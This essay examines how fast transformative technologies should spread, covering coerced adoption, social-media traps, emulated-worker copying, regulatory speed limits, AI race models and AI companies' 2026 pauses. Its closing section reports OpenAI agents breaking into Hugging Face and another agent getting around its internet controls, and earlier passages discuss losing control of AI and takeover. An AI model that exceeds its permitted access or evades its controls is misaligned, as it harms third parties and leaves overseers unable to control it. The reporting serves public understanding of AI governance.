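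Prices would push farmland into solar use well before that. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a hectare of solar farm produces about $26,000 worth of electricity a year, while a good hectare of wheat brings in perhaps $1,600. Many farmers would gladly sell, and food would become more expensive. A family that refused to sell might keep its farm but lose its neighbours, its river and its village shop.

Something similar has already happened on the Pacific island of Nauru, where foreign companies began mining phosphate in 1907 under colonial rule. After independence in 1968, the islanders took over the mines and kept digging, and for a time they were among the richest people in the world. Mining eventually ruined about 80 percent of the island. The damage took most of a century, and that slow pace alone did not save the land, although the islanders had decades in which they could have stopped.

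Faster growth would leave people less time to object. With one doubling a year, the solar farms described earlier would spread from 11 percent of the world's land to 86 percent in three years, and a lawsuit over a single farm can last longer than that. Forests also could not migrate fast enough to escape industry that crossed a continent in a decade, since trees spread by at most about a kilometre a year at the end of the last ice age.

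A takeover might make restraint easier, because a ruler with no rivals can leave land alone without falling behind. Competing firms and countries have less freedom to do so. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that competition makes low growth unstable, and points out that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. The danger of a single ruler is that nobody could object if the ruler wanted the land after all.

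### Leaving part of it alone

A spacefaring civilisation that spared the Earth would give up only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that this is no reason to expect a superintelligence that doesn't care about people to spare the planet. He compared it to someone with $170 billion, who does not give a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. The small size of the sacrifice is more encouraging if whoever controls the machines cares about the Earth even slightly. However, the factories would start on Earth and might use up much of it before building in space became easier.

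Most existing proposals set aside a fixed share. The biologist E. O. Wilson wanted to reserve half of the Earth's surface for nature, and in 2022 most of the world's governments agreed on a target of protecting 30 percent of land and sea by 2030. In 2019, the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan suggested using no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources and leaving the rest as wilderness.

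An eighth may sound overcautious, but it is only three doublings away from everything. At the 3.5 percent growth that Elvis and Milligan considered, those doublings take about 60 years, which is time in which people could bring growth to a halt. In general, if resource use doubles every D years and society needs R years to stop it, people have to start when the share in use is no more than

2^(-R/D)

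| Doubling time | Time from an eighth to everything | Share in use when a five-year response must start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | 84 percent |
| 2 years | 6 years | 18 percent |
| 1 year | 3 years | 3 percent |
| 1 month | 3 months | About a billionth of a billionth |

With monthly doubling, a limit would have to be in force before the growth began. Antarctica is a precedent. Governments agreed in 1991 to ban mining there before anyone had opened a commercial mine, so no company had to close one and no government had come to depend on the revenue. The rules for space are looser. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or the planets as territory, but since 2015 American law has allowed companies to own whatever they extract there, and no treaty limits how much they may take.

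## How adoption stops being voluntary

Governments could agree to leave Antarctica's minerals in the ground because none needed them. They find it much harder to agree on limits once refusing a technology has become painful. The accountant in the earlier example can avoid AI only by giving up her profession, and the citizens in *Gradual Disempowerment* cannot easily take back the work they have handed to machines.

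Refusing a technology can become harder in four ways. Somebody may force people to adopt it. Rivals who adopt it may take customers or jobs from those who don't. People may miss out because everyone they know uses it, which is one kind of network effect. Finally, older alternatives may disappear.

Philosophers disagree about whether all four routes count as coercion. Robert Nozick argued in a 1969 essay, roughly, that coercing someone requires threatening them with something worse than would otherwise happen. On that account, only force is clearly coercion. Serena Olsaretti later proposed a test for whether a choice is voluntary, which does not require a threat. She imagined a woman who is free to leave her city but would die in the desert around it. The woman does not stay voluntarily, because she has no acceptable alternative. By this test, any of the four routes can make a choice involuntary.

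### Four routes

From 1853, English law required parents to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox, and magistrates could fine those who refused. A parent who gave in to avoid the fine was plainly coerced. The word fits less well for a parent who wanted every child vaccinated and supported a law that bound her too, because a rule can compel each member of a group and still carry out a decision the group made together.

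Competition from power looms made cloth so cheap that more than 200,000 British hand weavers gradually lost their living, though no law made them give up their looms. A mill owner who sells cheaper cloth threatens nobody, and stopping customers from buying it would itself take force. But a weaver could hardly carry on as before. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as the others stay, so Cohen called them collectively unfree. Similarly, any one weaver might have found a niche for handwoven cloth, but there was no room for all 200,000. Harris Tweed is one such niche, since British law reserves the name for cloth that islanders weave by hand at home in the Outer Hebrides.

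Network effects involve even less of a threat. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes "resistors", who dislike a platform but join once staying away does too much harm to their social lives. It compares this to a party that people don't want to attend but feel they must because others are going. After Babel's *Gen Z, Social Media is Optional* rejects the idea that young people have no choice, citing a 23-year-old Harvard student who coined the word "appstinence" for living without personal social media accounts and keeping in touch by phone calls and other direct means. Her example shows that refusing is possible, but it may be much harder for a teenager whose football team announces its matches only on Instagram.

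Alternatives can disappear without anyone intending to pressure the people who use them. British telephone companies plan to switch off the old copper landline network in January 2027, because the equipment is wearing out and most customers have moved on. But some elderly people relied on the old lines for alarms that call for help, and some of those alarms failed on the new lines. Withdrawing a product is not usually considered coercion, but a forced transfer comes close to it when a customer has no safe substitute. The companies paused forced transfers after serious failures in 2023, and later delayed the deadline by about a year. The slow timetable gave them a chance to find the fault before every customer depended on the new system.

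These routes also differ in how easily people can go back. A government can repeal a law in a day, and friends who leave a platform together may lose very little. Rebuilding a copper network or reviving a lost craft would take years, even if everyone wanted to do it.

### A tipping point

A group can end up using a technology that none of its members wants. Suppose that adopting is worth -2 to each person, while refusing costs 10 times the share of people who have adopted. If that share is s, each person compares

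adopting: -2

refusing: -10s

and prefers to adopt once s is above 20 percent. Below 20 percent, nobody wants to join. Above it, everyone does, and they all end up at -2. If nobody had adopted, they would all have had 0.

By then, anyone who gave up the technology alone would fall from -2 to -10, so each person would want a payment worth 8 to do so. An economist who measured only that payment would conclude that the technology had made everyone better off by 8, when it had made everyone worse off by 2.

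Something first has to bring the share up to 20 percent. Some people may adopt the technology because they like it. If 15 percent do, adoption stops there, and everyone else is worse off by 1.5. If 25 percent do, refusing would leave the other 75 percent worse off by 2.5, so they join as well. A discount, a famous user or an order from a large employer could decide which of these happens.

A slow transition gives people time to decide together before they reach the threshold. In the earlier example of a five-year law, when the law took effect, adoption had reached about 16 percent if the technology spread slowly and about 96 percent if it spread quickly. With slow adoption, the law would take effect just before the threshold, while most people still wanted to refuse the technology, so they could comply by continuing to do what they preferred. Lawmakers facing fast adoption would have to persuade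 people to give up something they all now needed.

People can still get out later, but only if more than 80 percent of them leave at about the same time. Anyone who leaves first loses 8 until the others follow. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it.

Time helps only if people recognise the danger early, but the early signs are reassuring. At 10 percent adoption, refusing costs 1, half the cost of adopting. Anyone observing the refusers at that stage could reasonably report that opting out was easy.

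### Social media as a collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this pattern among TikTok and Instagram users in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025). In the summer of 2023, they ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, offering real money to encourage honest answers.

The researchers asked each student to value four weeks without an account in three situations. In the first, only that student left. In the second, the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to leave in return for payment. In the third, the researchers would shut down every participating student's account, including the student's own, and students could either ask for money or give up money to make it happen. The researchers said they would carry out this joint shutdown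 at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students.

The last two rows of the table come from a separate question about whether students would prefer a world without the platform. The results are in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
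| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Users who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
| All respondents who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The $55 corresponds to the misleading 8 in the tipping example, and the $24 that users would pay for everyone to leave corresponds to the true value of -2. The gap between $55 and -$24 suggests that being off TikTok while other students are on it costs the average user about $79 over four weeks.

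Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using a platform they wished would go away. To check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps. On average, users valued those apps even if everyone else lost them too, and only 5 percent of respondents preferred a world without them.

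The evidence that the trap exists is good, but its size is uncertain. Of the people who began the surveys, 57 percent for TikTok and 46 percent for Instagram agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Those who agreed may have been unusually keen on a break. The two ways of asking also give different answers about which platform traps more of its users. Some students may like the idea of a month without TikTok but not want it to disappear permanently.

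The second row of the table fits poorly with the simple tipping model, in which people leave gladly once most others have gone. When students heard that the researchers had asked everyone else to leave TikTok, the payment they wanted for leaving fell by only 29 percent. They may have doubted that many others would agree, or liked the idea of staying while others left. Either way, encouraging people to leave one at a time would probably not empty the platform, so getting users to leave together might require a binding rule.

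Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that a company can profit by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Messages from Android phones appear on iPhones in green bubbles instead of blue, which marks the sender as an outsider, and some American teenagers dread the green bubbles. "Coerced" is a better description when a company deliberately makes life worse for people who refuse, although it doesn't threaten anyone directly.

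### Orders to use AI

An employer can order staff to adopt a technology before it reaches a tipping point. In April 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, an online-shopping company, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation, and that teams who wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Later that year the head of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said he had dismissed engineers who missed his deadline to start using AI coding tools and had no good reason.

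An employer may normally decide which tools its staff use, and an engineer who objects can look for another job. That option helps her while other employers have different requirements. If competition leads all of them to require the same tool, she can no longer avoid it by changing employers.

The people who are told to use AI are not always the ones it harms. An engineer who reluctantly obeys may go home earlier, while a colleague who was never told to use it may have to deal with the extra work that others produce with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found signs of this extra work at a company that had introduced a "2x mandate" for AI. The number of proposed changes to its software rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, and AI wrote about 90 percent of them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

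The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, not by reviewing faster. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If these figures cover the same period as the growth in changes, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

The software did not obviously get worse. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were making 1.8 times as many changes but reversing only 1.4 times as many, so the share they reversed fell by about a fifth. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it, and people were now checking a smaller share of changes. The figures come from a single company and don't measure whether developers were happier or more tired. Still, they show that a mandate can change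 the work of people who had no say in it.

### When workers can copy themselves

Brain emulation could make competition much harsher, because a successful worker could be copied many times. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with no possessions and a loan to repay. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, and she agrees to further copies by the same reasoning.

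Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay. Copying continues until wages fall to about the lowest level that any upload with the right skills will accept. By then, there are more lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working may be copies of one woman. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, it would make little difference, because a few willing ones could fill the profession.

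Hanson did not think this had to make people poorer. He expected total wealth to rise, so someone who owned shares in the companies that financed uploads might stop working and still get richer. He advised people to diversify their investments and even sell part of their future wages in advance. This advice is useful to anyone with savings, but a young lawyer whose only asset is her training may find no buyer for her future wages once investors see the uploads coming. According to the Scientific American guest post *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, even shareholders might not be safe, because very clever uploads could probably find a way to take all their income.

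Selection would then change what the typical upload wanted. Uploads who insisted on holidays or dreaded deletion would have fewer copies than those who thought life was worth living even when it was hard or short. No upload would have to give up leisure, but within a few rounds of copying, most of the population might be descended from uploads who never wanted much of it.

### From a tiny edge to millions of copies

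According to *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012), the best upload in a field might be only 0.1 percent more effective than the second best and still end up with millions of times as many copies. A difference that small might earn an ordinary worker a slightly higher salary, but if every employer can hire a copy of the best upload, none has a reason to hire the second best.

One economic objection is that the runner-up could work for 0.1 percent less, leaving employers no reason to prefer either. This undercutting works as long as wages are above the cost of running an upload, so at first selection would favour willingness to accept low pay more than skill.

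Once pay can fall no further, skill determines which uploads can stay in work. Suppose the best upload does $10,010 worth of work a year and the runner-up does $10,000 worth. Making more copies of the best upload is profitable as long as a computer rents for less than $10,010 a year, and demand for computers to run those copies pushes up the rent. Once the rent passes $10,000, every copy of the runner-up loses money. The runner-up can't compete by working for less, because its earnings already don't cover the rent.

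Several things could interrupt this process:

- The best worker might refuse to be copied, or allow only a few copies in order to keep wages high.
- A trade that depends on fresh ideas might suffer if all its workers thought alike. Hanson expected identical workers to do better in jobs such as contract law, where a standard service and a good reputation matter more.
- Jobs differ, and people learn most of them by working alongside others, so the first upload to learn a job might stay ahead of a slightly cleverer newcomer.
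- Employers might be unable to detect such a small difference. If output varied by 10 percent from one task to the next, each upload would have to do about 80,000 tasks before a gap of 0.1 percent stood out. This would not protect the runner-up for long, because 80,000 copies could do one task each in an afternoon.
- A government could tax large families of copies. A tiny edge is easy to cancel, and a tax of 0.2 percent on the earnings of any mind with more than a thousand copies would outweigh an advantage of 0.1 percent.

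That tax would do little to offset the advantages described in Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Shulman's "superorganisms" are groups of related copies whose members will accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could save a worker at her most alert, when she was rested and undistracted. It could then start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy an hour later. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold. The group could also try thousands of training methods on copies of the same mind, keep the copy that learned most and delete the rest.

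Uploads who wanted to go on living could not compete in an unregulated market, because the groups would outbid them for computers. A country could ban the practice. But if economies doubled every few weeks, Shulman expected a country without such a ban to pull far ahead, so others might drop their rules to keep up. Countries that kept their bans might be attacked. In his example, a first strike destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find that horrifying, but a superorganism might accept the losses because it could replace the dead with new copies.

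It is uncertain how many people would agree to be deleted. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Even they may not volunteer to go through this thousands of times a day. But a few volunteers are enough for selection to work, and Shulman thought that only some form of global governance could prevent superorganisms from becoming the majority.

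### Keeping refusal possible

*The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) is a 2006 email exchange about whether governments could prevent any of this. The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", while Hanson insisted it was a forecast, not a recommendation. Hughes wanted limits on copying, a basic income and legal protection for uploads, including a rule that they must spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves.

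Hanson replied with an example about enforcement. Suppose running an upload costs $1 a year, but the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay them $1 million a year or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000. His copies will not complain to the authorities. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or know how many workers each product required. They would have to do this in every country, or uploads could move to one with no minimum wage. The 2026 memo gives early costs of at least $20,000 an hour, so uploads this cheap would be a long way off.

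Hughes agreed that the rules would have to be global. He thought they were worth pursuing even if they were hard to enforce, because most people still want today's labour laws even though plenty of employers evade them. He also expected better technology to make inspections cheaper, so that voters could decide how much surveillance they would accept in return for protection.

They also disagreed about speed. Hughes said that if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, he would want strong regulation to slow the change. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delay would make things worse, because computers would be cheap and plentiful by the time uploads arrived, so the first uploads could run faster and copy themselves more widely. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job.

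These arguments are compatible, because Hanson worried about delaying the first upload, while Hughes wanted to slow what happened afterwards. A cap on copies after the first upload would not create the overhang Hanson feared, as long as governments raised the cap gradually. It would give other people time to train, save or organise before a few families of copies took the available work.

Hanson and Hughes were closest to agreement on public support. Both thought that people who refused to upload would have a weaker claim to it, since an upload would be much cheaper to support. Hughes compared them to someone who refuses a cure for a disability and still expects employers to accommodate it, though he disliked treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. A government that followed this reasoning could pressure people to upload by cutting the benefits of those who declined, without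 ever ordering anyone to do it.

Refusing to upload might be sensible, however. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that nobody can be sure computers are capable of conscious thought. If they aren't, uploading would be a form of suicide, because it destroys the original brain and the replacement feels nothing. Agar thinks a 20 percent chance of this, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational, especially if medicine has given biological people very long lives.

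Whether a person should accept a risky upload depends on what each outcome is worth to her. Suppose staying biological is worth 100, successful uploading 110 and death 0. If uploading carries a 20 percent risk of death, it is worth 88 on average, so a sensible person stays biological. Success would have to be worth more than 125 to justify the risk. Now suppose that uploads take her job and the government cuts her benefits, so that staying biological is worth only 80. Uploading becomes the better bet, even though the risk of death is still 20 percent. If millions of people choose to upload, it therefore does not follow that they think it is safe, or that they would have chosen it without the pressure.

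The same pressure could also affect whether people keep separate identities. Sotala and Valpola describe how uploads, or people with brain implants, might merge their minds so that each could use everything the others knew. An economist who had merged with a physicist might notice connections that neither could have found alone. Sotala and Valpola ask whether merging should be restricted if its advantage in the labour market puts everyone under pressure to do it, but leave the question open.

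A complete ban on merging minds would stop even people who sincerely wanted to merge, perhaps including couples and close friends. A narrower law could forbid employers to demand merging, as some laws now forbid them to demand genetic tests, but it would not stop merged minds from founding their own companies and driving competitors out of business. Sotala and Valpola doubt that any law would have much effect if merging gave a large advantage and were hard to detect.

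For a while, fear might do more than the law to keep people from merging their minds. Merging could open all of a person's memories to someone else, including secrets that friends had trusted her to keep. An enemy might also create a mind with a hidden flaw and offer it as a partner. As long as these fears kept the merged minority small, people who wanted to stay separate would still have jobs to bargain with and enough votes to pass a law.

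## Choosing a pace and keeping to it

A legislature that has the votes to slow a technology still has to choose a speed, usually before anyone knows how harmful the technology is. The best speed depends a good deal on whether people can learn about the harm by waiting, as researchers study the technology and early signs of trouble appear, or only by using it.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

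Let µ be the probability that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that a sector cannot go back. A sector should switch once

extra output this year > µ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

Each year without a disaster lowers µ. If µ starts at 20 percent and people expect that any disaster would take 20 years to arrive, 20 years without one lower µ to about 8 percent. The safest sectors should therefore switch first, and riskier ones should follow as people grow more confident. If η were zero, every sector could switch as soon as the new technology was better, then switch back if something went wrong.

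In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, each sector has an even chance of being stuck, and the damage is one to five times what the sector produces. People discount the future at 4 percent a year, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula gives these dates:

| New technology improves by | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
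| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

A technology that improves faster should start to spread sooner, because it soon outperforms the old one. But it should take longer to reach the riskier sectors, partly because misusing a more capable technology does more damage. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. At 3.8 percent growth and a 4 percent discount rate, for example, output a century from now counts for about 82 percent as much as output today. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

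That extreme result is a poor guide to policy. It assumes a planner who will give up almost anything now for benefits in the distant future, and many people alive today would die before year 59. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster adoption can be better if regulation prevents misuse. Their more useful finding is that firms switch too early because other people bear part of the damage. A different tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know in detail how much harm the technology does in each one. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

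### Learning by use

In this model, people learn just as quickly whether one school uses the technology or all of them do. This assumption is hard to believe for many harms. If a product injures one user in 10,000 each year, people would learn nothing about the injuries by waiting a century with no users, while a one-year trial with 30,000 users has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case.

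The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. His argument is stronger for starting early than for reaching many users quickly. If a product injures about one in 10,000 users a year, the first injury would probably appear within days with 3 million users instead of 30,000. But if it took a year to withdraw the product, about 300 people would be hurt instead of three.

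### A speed limit that adjusts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore some of the harm or take more than its share of the gains.

Using only its own information, the regulator works out the adoption path it would choose and forbids the firm from going above it. The regulator adjusts this cap as it learns more. A city might allow 1,000 driverless taxis this year and plan to allow 5,000 next year, but stay at 1,000 if the first ones crash too often.

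Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model, including any tax, guarantees a better outcome in the worst case. The reasoning has two parts:

1. Suppose the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator can then do no better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path is worth.
2. Suppose the firm knows more. Under the cap, it can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. A firm that is biased towards speed will do so only if it has good reason to, and society then does at least as well.

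A firm that expected enormous profits might pay a tax and carry on. The cap also has the advantage that the regulator will never want to replace it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, no other rule with the same guarantee has this property.

The most important assumption is that adoption can't be reversed. Going slowly is valuable because the firm can stop at a low level if bad news arrives, which matters much less if it can scale back at any time. The proof also assumes that firm and society both gain from a good technology and lose from a bad one, so it doesn't cover a monopolist that holds back a useful product to keep prices high. Nor does it supply the numbers needed to set the cap, and a regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high for the guarantee to provide much protection.

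Waiting may also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, provided that making it safe gets no easier at larger scales.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A country that slows down may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. Its regulator may therefore want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will finish before the rival can catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when the regulator can keep both promises.

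The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. The regulator promises that the three leading companies together will never create a risk of more than about 5 percent a month, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late.

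1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the halvings take at least 17 months.
3. Companies have 30 months, made up of the 18 they would take at full speed and the 12 the regulator allows.
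4. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings take more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both promises.

A workable plan needs somewhat better research than that, because companies also have to develop the models. In Gan's main plan, the companies spend a year on safety alone while their computing power quadruples. They can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

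| Productivity of safety research | Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | Full speed | 75% | None |
| 0.69 of that | A year of safety work, then development | 8% | 13% |
| As assumed | The same plan | 2% | 13% |
| As assumed | Cheapest plan of this type, with 7.5 months of safety work | 8% | 4.1% |

The main plan's loss is more serious than 13 percent suggests, because customers would receive nothing for 30 months. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless, but in practice somebody would have to pay for the chips while the companies had nothing to sell. Even the plan with the smallest loss gives up about half of the services of the first two years.

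The inputs are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the rival's 12 months all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research using the project's guess that a regime of outside risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for comparable disasters. Starting from a lower risk would not change the productivity needed if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion, but it would make the sacrifice harder to justify.

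The results depend heavily on whether lessons from today's models still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, the main plan fails even at the assumed productivity. Gan finds that if knowledge fades and safety research becomes three times as productive with better models, the best time for a year-long pause can move from the beginning of the scenario to its ninth month. But waiting too long is dangerous, since three-quarters of the risk of going at full speed falls in the last three months.

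Slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. One proposed rule would cut the share of computing power spent on improving AI from 50 percent to 7.7 percent. Without progress in safety research, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models they had not learned to control.

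Keeping to a monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. Thirty months at the maximum risk would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The results in the table are much better only because risk stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator might do better to set a limit for the whole period, though it would still have to measure the risk, which nobody knows how to do.

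### Why rivals cut corners

Gan assumes that companies follow the rules. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask what teams would do without any.

Each of n teams has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety builds the technology first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

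Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/m, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds x to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = m/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race riskier. A larger m makes it safer, because cutting corners then matters less compared with being good at the work.

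Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for better-informed teams. With m = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. A reader of the discussion *AI arms race* pointed out that the model fixes each team's safety level in advance. A real laboratory's leaders might become much more careful if they believed their next system could kill everyone, so telling them how far they had got could reduce the danger.

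In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting an industry into more firms makes it faster and more dangerous, and that in some markets firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth -100, and there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Winning is then worth -12 on average. If a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk of catastrophe but gets none of the benefit, so losing is worth -20 on average and the firm races. This may explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions in it, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

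In the model, whether restricting computer chips lowers risk depends on the market. Firms with more resources always develop the technology sooner, but in some markets they also spend enough of those extra resources on safety to lower the risk. Mergers, a cautious public project, or a commitment that rivals believe could help, though mergers would also concentrate power.

### When rivals can stop together

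The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. If each side would rather stop as long as the other stops too, the problem is mostly trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

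Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, work out when two rival firms would choose to stop advancing for good. If another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 5 percent and carry a 2 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If the month would raise profits by only 1 percent with the same risk, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival does too.

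When each firm sees immediately what the other does, both stop by that point. A firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and, with nobody left to race, will stop too. If the firms learn of each other's actions too slowly, they may both race forever because each expects the other to, and disaster is then certain.

Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. With very little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can then make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm is tempted to wait until it confirms that the other has stopped.

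These findings are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. Knowing a rival's capabilities may encourage a firm to take more risks, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safer for the firm to stop too. But an agreement between firms would not necessarily produce a good pace. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model weigh the danger against their own profits, and a regulator who counted everyone's losses would presumably stop them much earlier.

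### The record of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

Anthropic soon applied the same condition to itself. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. A company that expects its rivals to continue has good reason to add such a condition, but if every company adds one and the race is close, none of them will pause.

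OpenAI paused some of its work after security incidents involving its agents. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company then suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, after another agent got around its internet controls, OpenAI announced a broader halt covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of its next model.

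Companies can evidently stop at short notice, but one company's two-week pause is little evidence of whether rivals would stay stopped for a year. In August the technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, and noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The main proposals were a White House plan to vet leading models before release and an industry standards body that Hassabis suggested.

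On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Governments were less keen. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". At the end of September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not slow the companies down.

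The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold further talks. The American government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel might help each country learn what the other is doing, but neither promised to limit its pace.

The clearest voluntary delay came on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) put the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that dozens of engineers had already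 moved from improving the models' abilities to areas such as safety and monitoring. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

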